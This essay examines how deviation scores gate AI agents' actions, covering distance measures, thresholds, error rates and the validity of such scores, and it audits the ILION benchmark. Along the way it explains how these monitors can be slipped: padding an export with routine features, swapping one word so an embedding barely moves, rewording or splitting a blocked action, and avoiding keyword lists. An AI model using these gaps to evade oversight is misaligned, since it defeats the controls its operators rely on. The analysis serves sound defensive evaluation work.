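# Deviation scores as gates on AI actions: how a single safety number is validated

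## What is a deviation score, and how does it decide whether an AI may act?

A deviation score is a single number that measures how far an action proposed by an AI system, or the internal state behind that action, is from a chosen reference. The reference might be a written description of the system's job, a collection of past runs that went well, or the behaviour of another system that its operators trust. Engineers mostly apply these scores to agents, which are language models connected to software functions, called tools, that let them send an email, move money or edit a file. Many of these actions are hard to undo, so the check has to happen before they take effect. The gate is the rule that computes a proposed action's score and compares it with a threshold to determine whether the action goes ahead.

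Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, formally defines a gate as a function that takes the effects the agent has already had, the action it now proposes and one or more scores, and then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. This definition doesn't require a measure of distance. A gate can also check a list of conditions, as in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), where a tool call goes ahead only if the tool is available and the agent has identified everything the request mentions, such as a person or a file. For a deviation gate, someone describes or records what is normal instead of listing what is forbidden, and the gate refuses actions based on their distance from normal.

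However, an unusual action is not necessarily unauthorised, and an unauthorised action is not necessarily harmful. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes an agent that normally calls a flight tool directly but one day calls a weather tool first. The run departs from the expected pattern, but the answer is still correct. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe the opposite case. One transfer of 4,800 dollars is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are a known way of keeping a large payment under a regulatory limit. An agent with full permission to make transfers could do this without any single action looking odd.

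### The reference and the representation

To build a working gate, a designer chooses the reference, the representation (the form in which the action reaches the gate), the distance measure, the threshold, and what happens when an action is blocked. The gate in *ILION* (Chitan, 2026), for instance, uses a role description as its reference, represents the role and the action with 21 hand-chosen features, measures the cosine distance between the two, and blocks any action whose distance is above 0.40.

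A role description can be written before the agent has done anything, but it is only as complete as its author made it. Past runs capture habits that nobody thought to write down, but someone must decide which runs to include. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, include only runs whose outcome confirms success, which left them 64 of 660 runs on a customer-service benchmark. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks, ask for at least 500 reference runs for the most consequential agents, and want human validators to mark at least a tenth of them as acceptable reasoning. They worry, sensibly, that a reference built from runs in which the agent behaved badly would make bad behaviour the norm. References also become outdated, so when a provider updates the underlying model, Narayanan and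 Nagaraj would suspend the agent until its owners have built a new reference.

The representation matters at least as much, because the gate cannot react to anything the representation leaves out. The simplest kind of representation uses hand-chosen features. Someone writes a list of properties, such as "deletes data", and software marks which ones an action has. Anyone can read the result, but it omits any property that isn't on the list.

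A text embedding avoids the list. A separate neural network turns a piece of text into a few hundred numbers, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, but it is unclear which kinds of similarity the numbers reflect. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) changed "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness. The embeddings of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, a distance of about 0.04. The production gate under audit fired only at a distance of at least 0.4.

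Internal activations are the numbers the agent's own model computes internally as it runs. Naagarajan and Streif read them at the last word-piece of the prompt, just before the agent acts, which gives between 3,584 and 8,192 numbers depending on the model. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

Action probabilities measure how likely the agent was to take each action, including the ones it did not take. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), the agent has 17 possible actions, 16 tool calls and a reply. The model's next-word probabilities give the chance that it starts a tool call, and the probabilities of the tool names divide that chance among the 16 tools. If the model has a 0.8 probability of starting a tool call and, once it does, a 0.25 probability of choosing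 the email tool, then "send an email" has probability 0.2.

### Four distances

Write u for the reference's list of numbers and v for the action's. Cosine distance compares their directions:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 for lists that point in the same direction, 1 for lists at right angles and 2 for lists that point in opposite directions. If no entry is negative, the distance cannot exceed 1.

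Take four features in the order read, write, export, external, each marked 1 if the action has it and 0 if not. An agent whose role is to read and write records has the reference (1,1,0,0). The gate blocks above 0.4. (The Euclidean column belongs to the next formula.)

| Proposed action | Features | Cosine distance | Decision at 0.4 | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write a record | (1,1,0,0) | 0 | allow | 0 |
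| Read, write and export it internally | (1,1,1,0) | 0.18 | allow | 1 |
| Export to an outsider | (0,0,1,1) | 1 | block | 2 |
| Read a record only | (1,0,0,0) | 0.29 | allow | 1 |
| Read, write and export to an outsider | (1,1,1,1) | 0.29 | allow | 1.41 |

The top three rows get the results one would hope for. Reading and writing match the role exactly. Adding an internal export gives a cosine of 2/(√2 × √3), or about 0.82, and so a distance of 0.18. The role does not mention exporting, but the gate allows this small excess. An export to an outsider shares no feature with the role, so it scores 1, and it is the only action in the table that the gate stops.

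The last two rows show a weakness in the score. An agent that reads and writes the record on its way to sending it outside scores 0.29 and passes, because the two familiar features dilute the two foreign ones. An agent that only reads the record also scores 0.29, so no threshold can separate the two.

Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, so it also ignores quantity. If the features counted records instead of marking them present, reading and writing ten thousand records would be (10000,10000,0,0), which points in the same direction as the role's vector and scores 0.

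Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(u, v) = ‖u − v‖ = √( Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Euclidean distance reflects quantity. In the table, it separates the bare read (1) from the full export to an outsider (1.41), though it now gives the bare read and the internal export the same score. It doesn't account for how much each entry normally varies, so a routine change in one feature counts as much as an unprecedented change of the same size in another. Switching between cosine and Euclidean distance often has no real effect. Frias points out that for lists scaled to length 1, the Euclidean distance equals √(2(1 − cosine similarity)), so the two measures put every action in the same order.

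Mahalanobis distance repairs the problem of scale. It needs a set of reference cases rather than a single one, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each entry and the degree to which each pair of entries moves together:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the reference runs. An action that differs from the mean only in the second feature, by 0.5, is 5 standard deviations out, so its Mahalanobis distance is 5. The same offset in the first feature gives 0.5. Euclidean distance is 0.5 in both cases. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an action one unit above the mean in both has a distance of about 1.03. An action one unit above the mean in one and one unit below in the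 other has a distance of about 4.5, because the two features almost never differ by that much in the reference runs.

A few dozen runs are too few to estimate the covariances among thousands of activations well. Naagarajan and Streif leave the covariances out. They divide each activation's offset by its own standard deviation and take the root mean square of the results. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), a monitor for robots, keeps the full covariance matrix and adds a small constant to its diagonal to stabilise the calculation. Both distances depend only on the centre and spread of the good runs. If those runs fall into two clusters, a point halfway between the clusters can get the lowest score of all, even though no good run has ever been there.

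A deviation score also doesn't show whether the reference cases were good. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) computes the distance from a user's prompt to the mean of known safe prompts and to the mean of known unsafe ones, and keeps the smaller. A dangerous request of a familiar kind therefore gets a low deviation score. This suits their system, which uses the distance only to find novel prompts and leaves blocking to a separate classifier, but anyone who read the score as a measure of danger would mistake the request for a safe one.

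Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of actions, p for the agent and q for the reference:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree and grows as the agent puts more probability on actions that are rare under the reference. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping the distributions can change the result. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.90 to reading a file, 0.05 to archiving it and 0.05 to deleting it. If an agent lowers reading to 0.80 and raises archiving to 0.15, its divergence is about 0.07. The divergence is the same if the agent raises deleting to 0.15 instead, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, not on what the actions do.

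For a single observed action, the formula reduces to −ln q(a), the surprise of that action under the reference. *CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers questions about drug interactions cautiously 96% of the time, then gives a confident answer without a source. That answer has a reference probability of 0.04, so it scores about 3.2, above the example's threshold of 2.50. *CENTRY* adds that crossing the threshold "does not prove the observed action is harmful", which is right because the confident answer may well be true.

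KL divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the reference gives probability 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. *Qualixar OS* (2026) applies it to AI judges and suspends a judge whose scores have drifted by more than 0.877 from their starting distribution. With base-2 logarithms the divergence ranges from 0 to 1, but with natural logarithms its maximum is 0.693, so no judge could reach the threshold.

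### The threshold and the block

How a builder sets the threshold depends on the data available. If the builder has only good runs, the usual method is to use a quantile. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that 10% of trusted runs exceed it. This fixes in advance how many good runs the monitor will flag, but doesn't show how many bad ones it will catch. If the builder also has labelled failures, they can try each threshold and count the good runs flagged and the failures missed. Lyu and colleagues mention Youden's statistic, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, as one quantity to maximise. Other thresholds are constants in the code. Frias examined 11 places in published software that looked like similarity gates and found that nine were, with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95.

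When the score passes the threshold, a gate can refuse the action or respond in another way. Lyu and colleagues' robot monitor pauses execution. *TrajAD* (2026), which uses a trained detector instead of a distance, halts the run before the next step. The rule-based gate in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* makes the agent ask the user what they meant, or defer. These responses differ considerably in how much they disrupt the task, and an agent that keeps running after a refusal may try a different action.

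### Counting the errors

A gate either allows or blocks an action, and the action is either harmful or acceptable, so there are four possible results. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 proposed actions, 20 of them harmful.

| | Harmful (20) | Acceptable (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 15 caught | 49 blocked by mistake |
| Gate allows | 5 missed | 931 allowed correctly |

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, 15 of 64, or about 23%. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, 2%. The miss rate and the false-block rate each use only one column of the table, but precision uses both, so it falls as harmful actions become rarer even if the gate stays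 the same.

What a miss rate means depends on what the left-hand column counts as a bad case, and published tests define this differently. Naagarajan and Streif count failed tasks, most of them runs in which the agent gave up. Ray counts violations of a stated policy. A low miss rate in either test shows that the score catches most of those failures or violations, but a claim that it also catches most harmful actions needs a separate argument.

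Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To judge a score without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as one half. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks the cases perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

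The read-and-export example shows how to compute AUROC and why it can mislead. If the two exports to an outsider count as harmful and the other three actions as acceptable, there are six pairs of one harmful and one acceptable action. The plain outside export (1.00) scores worse than all three acceptable actions. The padded one (0.29) scores worse than two of them and ties with the bare read, which counts as half a pair. The total is 5.5 pairs out of 6, an AUROC of 0.92, which most papers would present as a good result. Yet at the threshold of 0.4, the gate misses the padded export, one of the two harmful actions. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches both but also blocks the bare read, which is part of the agent's job.

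Ray also argues, more generally, that an AUROC does not identify any particular pair of error rates, so a buyer should ask for the pair, for example at most 5% of violations missed and at most 10% of acceptable actions blocked. In one of Ray's tests, a mid-sized language model scored 132 task instructions and reached an AUROC of 0.813. With its threshold calibrated to keep misses below 10%, it missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions.

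### Gate, alarm and training penalty

So far, the score has been used only to decide whether a single action may proceed when the agent proposes it. The relevant measures for this use are the error rates at the chosen threshold, because the gate acts on each case separately.

An alarm uses the same number to rank cases for human review, so the threshold matters less than the order. A reviewer who can read twenty runs a day wants the twenty most worth reading, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time instead of stopping a job. Naagarajan and Streif recommend their own score for this use only, because most of its flags would be false where failures are rare. Narayanan and Nagaraj write that a single threshold "collapses two different decisions", whether a case is worth a human look and whether to take the agent offline, so they use two thresholds. A score up to one and a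 half times the limit sends the agent to a reviewer while it keeps working. A higher score, or a flag that persists too long, takes the agent out of service. In their simulation, all ten undisturbed agents stayed within bounds and all seven disturbed ones went offline, but the data were synthetic vectors with a large shift added by hand, so the result does little more than check the arithmetic.

In a training penalty the number enters the goal that the system learns to pursue. The trainer maximises

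expected reward − β × deviation from the reference

where β sets the price of deviating. With language models the deviation is commonly the KL divergence from an earlier version of the same model. There is no threshold and nobody blocks anything. Training adjusts the system until deviating further would cost more than it earns, which also means that training favours whatever earns reward in ways the distance does not register. A milder form of the same pressure needs no training. Lyu and colleagues have their robot generate several candidate actions, predict how far each would fall from what an expert would do, and carry out the one with the lowest prediction.

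A score can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. A decent ranking is enough for an alarm but may give an unusable gate, as Ray's 78% shows. A ranking or a pair of error rates measured on a system that took no account of the score can't show how well the score will work once a system has been trained against it.

### What one number buys and what it leaves out

Deviation scores have practical advantages. Comparing two short lists of numbers takes very little time (Chitan reports 143 microseconds per decision), while checking an action with a second language model can take seconds. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same input, so an auditor can reproduce a disputed decision. A manager can state the rule in one sentence, such as "Stop any action that scores above 0.4." A score is also easy to plot over time. Marín and Chaudhary propose an index from −1 to +1 and extrapolate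 its trend to estimate when an agent will leave its safe range, though they have not yet tested this on data.

A deviation score measures distance from the reference, which has no fixed relation to how much damage an action could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore keep a separate impact score from 1 to 10, where 1 is looking up information and 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. An agent that drifts slightly at level 10 may deserve more attention than one that drifts a long way at level 1.

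A single score also doesn't show what kind of problem occurred. The integrity score in *AgentAudit* runs from 0 to 100 and combines planning, tool choice, step order, tool response time and other factors. A run can lose points because a server was slow or because the agent changed its plan, and the total doesn't show which.

The score also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the threshold was about 0.02 for agents with 500 reference runs and about 0.05 for agents with 50, largely because an average over fewer runs varies more. A drift of 0.03 would therefore raise an alarm for an agent with 500 reference runs but be treated as noise for an agent with 50.

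People tend to read a score between 0 and 1 as a probability. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) rightly holds that an output of 0.7 should mean a violation is 70% likely, rather than being "an arbitrary severity score". A cosine distance of 0.7, however, means only that two lists of numbers point in rather different directions. Before it can be used to estimate risk, somebody has to count how often actions with that score did damage.

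## What must be shown before such a score can stand for harm?

A deviation score is not measured in units of damage, so using it as a measure of harm needs justification. Psychologists have long had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They consider a score valid to the extent that evidence supports a particular interpretation of it. For a gate, validity depends on which of three properties the score is supposed to track.

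### Unusual, unauthorised and harmful

An action is unusual if it differs from what the agent normally does. It is unauthorised if it breaks a rule or exceeds a permission set by someone entitled to set it. It is harmful if it causes damage. Past behaviour shows whether an action is unusual, and the rules and permissions show whether it is unauthorised, but someone has to find out what happened afterwards to know whether it was harmful.

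For example, an agent might read clients' records and export a monthly statement to each client. Its actions are described by the four earlier features (read, write, export, external) plus a fifth, message. Its usual action, which is also the reference, is (1,0,1,1,0). The gate again blocks any action whose cosine distance from the reference is above 0.4.

| Proposed action | Features | Distance | Decision | Unusual | Unauthorised | Harmful |
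|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual statement to the right client | (1,0,1,1,0) | 0 | allow | no | no | no |
| First message to an approved client | (0,0,0,1,1) | 0.59 | block | yes | no | no |
| Usual export to the wrong recipient | (1,0,1,1,0) | 0 | allow | no | yes | yes |
| Usual statement to a client whose email a thief controls | (1,0,1,1,0) | 0 | allow | no | no | yes |
| Opening an archived record outside the agent's remit, copying nothing | (1,0,0,0,0) | 0.42 | block | yes | yes | no |

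The gate blocks a harmless greeting and lets a client's records go to a stranger. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because a gate strict enough to stop the misdirected export would also stop every routine statement. The gate also blocks access to the archived record, but permission had no effect on that score. A read that the agent was entitled to make would also score 0.42, so the block doesn't show that the gate enforces permissions.

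### Four accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate tests for which no single outcome is an adequate standard. Researchers set out a nomological network, a system of laws linking the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and then check its predictions. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale support the anxiety interpretation, while negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition.

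A network of predictions for a deviation score might include high scores for actions that led to recorded losses, a higher score when an experimenter swaps in the wrong recipient, and no relation between the score and the client's language. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions than to many similar ones, and they want every step of the inference to be explicit and public. They write that "rationalization is not construct validation," so a plausible explanation of why distance ought to matter is not enough.

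The psychologist Samuel Messick, writing on educational testing in 1989 and 1995, extended the question to how people use a score. He treated a test's content, its structure, its relations to outside measures and the effects of its use as different kinds of evidence for one overall judgement of validity. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), he considered the consequences of use fundamental to validity because they reflect values that also shape how people understand the construct.

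Suppose a school holds back children who score badly on a readiness test. A correlation between the test and later marks doesn't justify the policy, because the school also needs to know that the extra year helps. An operator that blocks high-scoring actions likewise needs evidence that blocking does more good than harm, after counting the delayed orders and unanswered clients. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it. Whatever one calls them, a gate needs evidence both for what its score means and for using that score to block actions.

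Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. Whoever proposes to use a score sets out the inferences that lead from an observed performance to a decision, then examines each one. For a gate, the scoring inference turns a proposed action into a number such as 0.59. Generalisation assumes that similar cases would get similar results. Extrapolation links the number to damage in the world, and a decision rule turns the number into a block. Kane does not accept a use as valid if any of its inferences are doubtful or poorly defined. Even if the distance is calculated perfectly, the gate is therefore not validated until someone has defended the extrapolation to damage.

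*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute correlates with others. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) describes an intermediate case in which a trait probably exists but nobody can be sure that changes in it change the measuring device's readings.

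Deviation scores are in roughly that position. AI actions can do damage, but only after the gate has computed its score, so the damage can't have caused the score. The attribute would have to be present when the agent proposes the action, such as the action's tendency to do damage in that situation. An experimenter can test whether that tendency affects the score by changing only the fact that makes the action harmful. In the table, changing the recipient leaves the distance at 0, so that score fails the test.

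### Which account suits a gate?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares these accounts as foundations for testing what language models can do, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He doubts that a model has reasoning as an internal attribute in the sense Borsboom and colleagues require. He also thinks Messick and Kane offer too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

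Both objections are weaker for harm. A misdirected payment clearly exists, and an operator can define the loss before testing. Freiesleben also accepts that the accounts may be complementary, and that his preferred one would need ideas from Messick and Kane's tradition if the focus moved to legal or ethical implications, which a gate raises from the start. I would therefore use Kane's argument as the framework and add the predictions from Cronbach and Meehl and the causal experiment from Borsboom and colleagues.

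In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that the wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence must be. They distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. For a gate, the claim that an action is 0.59 from the reference requires only a correct calculation. The claim that actions above 0.4 break the rules requires labelled cases, and the claim that they are dangerous requires a definition of damage and a record of when it occurred.

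### Six claims and how to refute them

The argument from a deviation score to a justified block rests on six claims, each of which a tester could show to be false.

| Claim | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| People other than the score's designer can define and label harm | Independent labellers who know what happened can't agree on which actions did harm |
| The representation keeps the facts that make an action harmful | A harmful action and a harmless one have the same representation |
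| Greater distance means greater expected harm | Average damage stays flat or falls as distance grows, or rises only because of a confound |
| The threshold matches a stated tolerable risk | The actions that the gate allows do more damage than the operator agreed to accept |
| The relation holds in the deployment setting | Fresh cases from that setting show no relation, or a reversed one |
| The relation survives use as a gate | Switching the gate on does not reduce total harm |

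**Defining harm.** *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists five families of harm, including demeaning a social group, losing someone money and damaging the environment. It leaves each team to decide what "harm" means, but a gate's designer has to settle on a definition before testing. Cronbach and Meehl explain why, using a test of aggressiveness as their example. If one researcher counts only overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that the test works will convince the first that it doesn't. A bank that counts lost money and a regulator that also counts privacy breaches could disagree about a gate in the same way. A narrow definition, such as "client data reached someone not entitled to it", gives them something to count, but the result covers no other kind of harm.

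A tester can check whether the representation keeps the facts relevant to harm, without any incident data, by writing pairs of actions that differ only in the harmful fact. Frias's swap of "withhold" for "administer" was a test of this kind. Irrelevant facts can also influence the score. Cronbach and Meehl consider a supposed creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation applies to a deviation score that correlates 0.40 with the length of a run, but only if length has no bearing on harm.

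Even a representation that includes the right facts can rank actions by harm in the wrong order. If the designer adds a sixth feature, "recipient does not own the record", the misdirected export becomes (1,0,1,1,0,1) and its distance rises from 0 to 0.13. That is still below the harmless first message's score of 0.59.

Expected harm is the probability of damage multiplied by its average size, and the claim is that

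E[harm | distance = d] increases with d.

A gate can catch most harmful actions even when the actions it blocks would do less damage on average than the ones it allows. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 actions score above the threshold and are blocked. Of those 1,000, 40 would do damage averaging 250 dollars. Of the 9,000 below the threshold, 10 do damage averaging 45,000 dollars. The gate catches 80% of the harmful actions and blocks about 10% of the acceptable ones, but it prevents only 10,000 of the 460,000 dollars of damage, about 2%. Expected harm is 10 dollars per action above the threshold and 50 dollars per action below it.

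A working gate makes the relation between score and harm harder to measure, because nobody learns what a blocked action would have done. The tester needs a simulation, or a trial period in which the software records scores but lets the actions proceed.

A threshold of 0.4 implies a decision about acceptable risk. Before anyone can check the threshold, the operator has to state the tolerable risk and whether it applies on average or to each action. Allowed actions could have an average risk of 1 in 10,000 while those just below the threshold have a risk of 1 in 100.

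A score that tracks harm overall can fail to do so for particular groups. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health-care models that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because patients with the same needs but less access to care had cost less in the past. Only 18% of the patients whom one model selected for extra help were Black. A deviation score could fail similarly if its reference came mostly from one kind of client, so that legitimate requests from other clients scored as distant. Testers should compare harm at the same score across the clients the agent will serve and the tasks it will perform.

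**Using the score as a gate.** Cronbach and Meehl note that a test may still measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. A gate raises the same problem, because an agent that is blocked may reword its action, split it up or use another tool. If the new version scores lower, the gate has helped only if it also does less damage. This can be checked with a closed-loop test, in which the agent can respond to being blocked, ideally by switching the gate on for a random half of tasks and comparing the damage. Selecting or training a system to pass the gate increases the risk that scores will fall without a matching fall in damage, which is a Goodhart effect.

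When a prediction fails, the score, the theory or the experiment may be wrong, as Cronbach and Meehl note. A designer who changes the score in response needs fresh data to test the new version. Until the evidence is in, they write, the user has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions", although the test may suggest cases to examine by other means. An unproven deviation score could therefore be used to send actions to a reviewer, but it should not be the only basis for allowing or blocking them. Allowing an action that can't be undone is also a terminal decision.

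### Repeatable scores and the designer's own labels

The fact that a fixed formula is repeatable is not evidence that it is valid. A gate that blocked every action whose description had an odd number of letters would be just as repeatable. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) makes the general point that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity, and that researchers often confuse the two.

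A score must still be reliable before it can stand for harm. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hard to believe of a teacher with over 26 years' experience. They also expect a reliable measure to give similar results for similar inputs, as well as identical results for identical ones. Testing a gate for this means rewording an action without changing its effect and checking that the score barely changes. A fixed formula can fail this test even though it always gives the same score for the same input.

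Agreement with labels written by the score's designer is weak evidence that the score measures harm. Suppose a designer believes that exports are dangerous, so she chooses features that give exports a high distance and then labels every export in the test set as harmful. The score will match the labels almost perfectly, even if no export has ever hurt anyone. The test can reveal programming mistakes, but mostly it shows that she used the same belief to build the score and to label the test set.

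Using a different person or system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating may be no better a standard than the test researchers want to check against it. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, which it defines as a new arrest. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, and that agreement would hide how imperfectly arrests record crime. Language models that label harm need the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges and notes that measurement errors can be systematic as well as random. If a judge and a gate share a systematic error, their agreement will conceal it. Labellers who have seen neither the score nor its features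 are a better standard, and records of actual losses are better still.

### Claiming only to enforce authorised scope

A gate's maker can reasonably avoid much of this burden by claiming only that the gate keeps an agent within its authorised scope. The maker then doesn't have to show that every blocked action would have caused harm. A company may want its billing agent to do only billing because it can't foresee every way the agent might do damage. The narrower claim also fits Salaudeen and colleagues' rule, since it is closer to what a tester can measure. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) similarly accept that claims about particular behaviours can hold even when a broad reading of a safety score does not.

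To support the claim, someone with authority must write down the scope clearly enough for independent readers to agree on whether an action falls within it. Past runs alone can't define the scope, because they may omit permitted actions that the agent never had occasion to take. The representation must contain the facts on which permission depends, such as who owns a record and who will receive it. The operator must state tolerable rates of missed violations and mistaken blocks, and testers must measure both against labels from people applying the written scope. Ray's tests, which count policy violations, are closer to this standard than to a test of harm. The results must also hold in deployment and after the agent starts reacting to blocks.

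The maker no longer has to show that distance increases with damage, but still has to show that it separates authorised actions from unauthorised ones. It doesn't in the statement example, where the authorised first message scores 0.59 and the unauthorised export scores 0. A simple check that the recipient owns the record would correctly allow the message and block the export. A deviation score is more useful where nobody can write such a rule in advance, though the test cases are also harder to label there.

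The maker must also describe the gate accurately. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people come to treat measurements as if they were the constructs being measured, so an operator who sees "safety score: 0" will probably conclude that the action is safe. But even a perfect scope gate would let the agent send a statement to the client whose email a thief controls, because sending it is within the agent's scope.

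## How have the makers of these gates tested them?

Most makers test a gate by writing a list of proposed actions, labeling each one acceptable or not, and counting how often the gate's decisions match those labels. ILION is worth examining in detail because Chitan has published its formulas, most of its thresholds, its error counts and its code. Readers can check the numbers against one another, and several are inconsistent.

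### The ILION benchmark

Chitan wants ILION to block any action that exceeds the authority implied by an agent's role, so the test needs labels for whether an action is within that authority rather than whether it does damage. His benchmark has 400 scenarios, each with a role description, a text that prompts the agent to act, the action it proposes, the correct verdict and a written reason for that verdict. He used 20 scenarios to set the thresholds and the other 380 for the test. Half of the 380 are benign, and the rest are attacks in eight categories, which range from prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the agent reads) to destructive actions. He wants ILION to catch cases such as a scheduling agent that reads a doctored calendar invitation and exports customers' personal data. No agent carried out any of these actions, and the test only compares ILION's verdicts with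 Chitan's.

| System | Attacks caught (of 190) | Benign actions blocked (of 190) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILION | 152 (80.0%) | 15 (7.9%) | 0.85 |
| Lakera Guard | 167 (87.9%) | 56 (29.5%) | 0.81 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12 (6.3%) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 (0.5%) | 0 | 0.01 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of bad cases caught. ILION's precision was 91.0%, but half of the test scenarios were attacks, and precision would be lower where attacks are rare. With that even split, a gate that blocked every action would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. ILION's F1 of 0.85 is clearly better.

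OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3 detect violent, hateful or otherwise offensive text, which a request to export customer records doesn't contain. Chitan includes them to show that such filters can't gate actions, and he says that OpenAI doesn't sell its filter for this purpose. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for applications built on language models, is a more serious competitor to ILION. It caught 15 more attacks than ILION but also blocked 41 more benign actions, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a blocked benign action.

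Chitan ran Lakera Guard at its default setting but set ILION's thresholds on scenarios from the same benchmark. A different threshold might have given Lakera Guard a better or worse pair of error rates than ILION's. More fundamentally, the queries he describes gave the rival products the prompting text and the proposed action but not the agent's role, which determines whether an action is a violation in this benchmark. The comparison shows that ILION does better at this task than products used off the shelf, but not that measuring distance from a role is the better method.

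Chitan says he made the benign scenarios as challenging as possible, with bulk operations and authorised emergency actions that look like attacks. But the test seems milder than that. He rates 136 of the 380 scenarios as easy, and only 36 of those are attacks, so the other 100 are benign, out of 190 benign scenarios in total. An office's ordinary work may be easier still, or it may be full of odd requests that the scenarios don't cover, so the 7.9% false-block rate could overestimate or underestimate the rate in any particular deployment.

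### How much of the result comes from distance?

ILION blocks an action if any of three conditions holds: the cosine distance between role and action ("drift") is above 0.40, their cosine similarity ("resonance") is below a separate threshold, or a signal for one of eight attack categories is above 0.45. The attack signals come from word lists that Chitan compiled, one for each category, and the benchmark uses the same eight categories.

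Chitan credits 81 of the 152 catches to the layer that checks for suspicious vocabulary, so about half of ILION's success requires no reference. His idea of what an attack sounds like shaped both the word lists and the test scenarios, which matters even if he copied no words from the lists into the scenarios. A designer who believes that exports are dangerous and then labels every export as harmful has the same problem. Chitan also points out that an attacker who knew the lists could avoid the words on them.

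The drift and resonance layers are the same measurement. Drift is 1 minus resonance, so if t is the resonance threshold, the two conditions amount to one:

block if distance > min(0.40, 1 − t)

The stricter of the two thresholds decides every case, so the other has no effect. Lowering the distance threshold would catch any extra cases that resonance catches, although Chitan describes resonance as complementary to drift.

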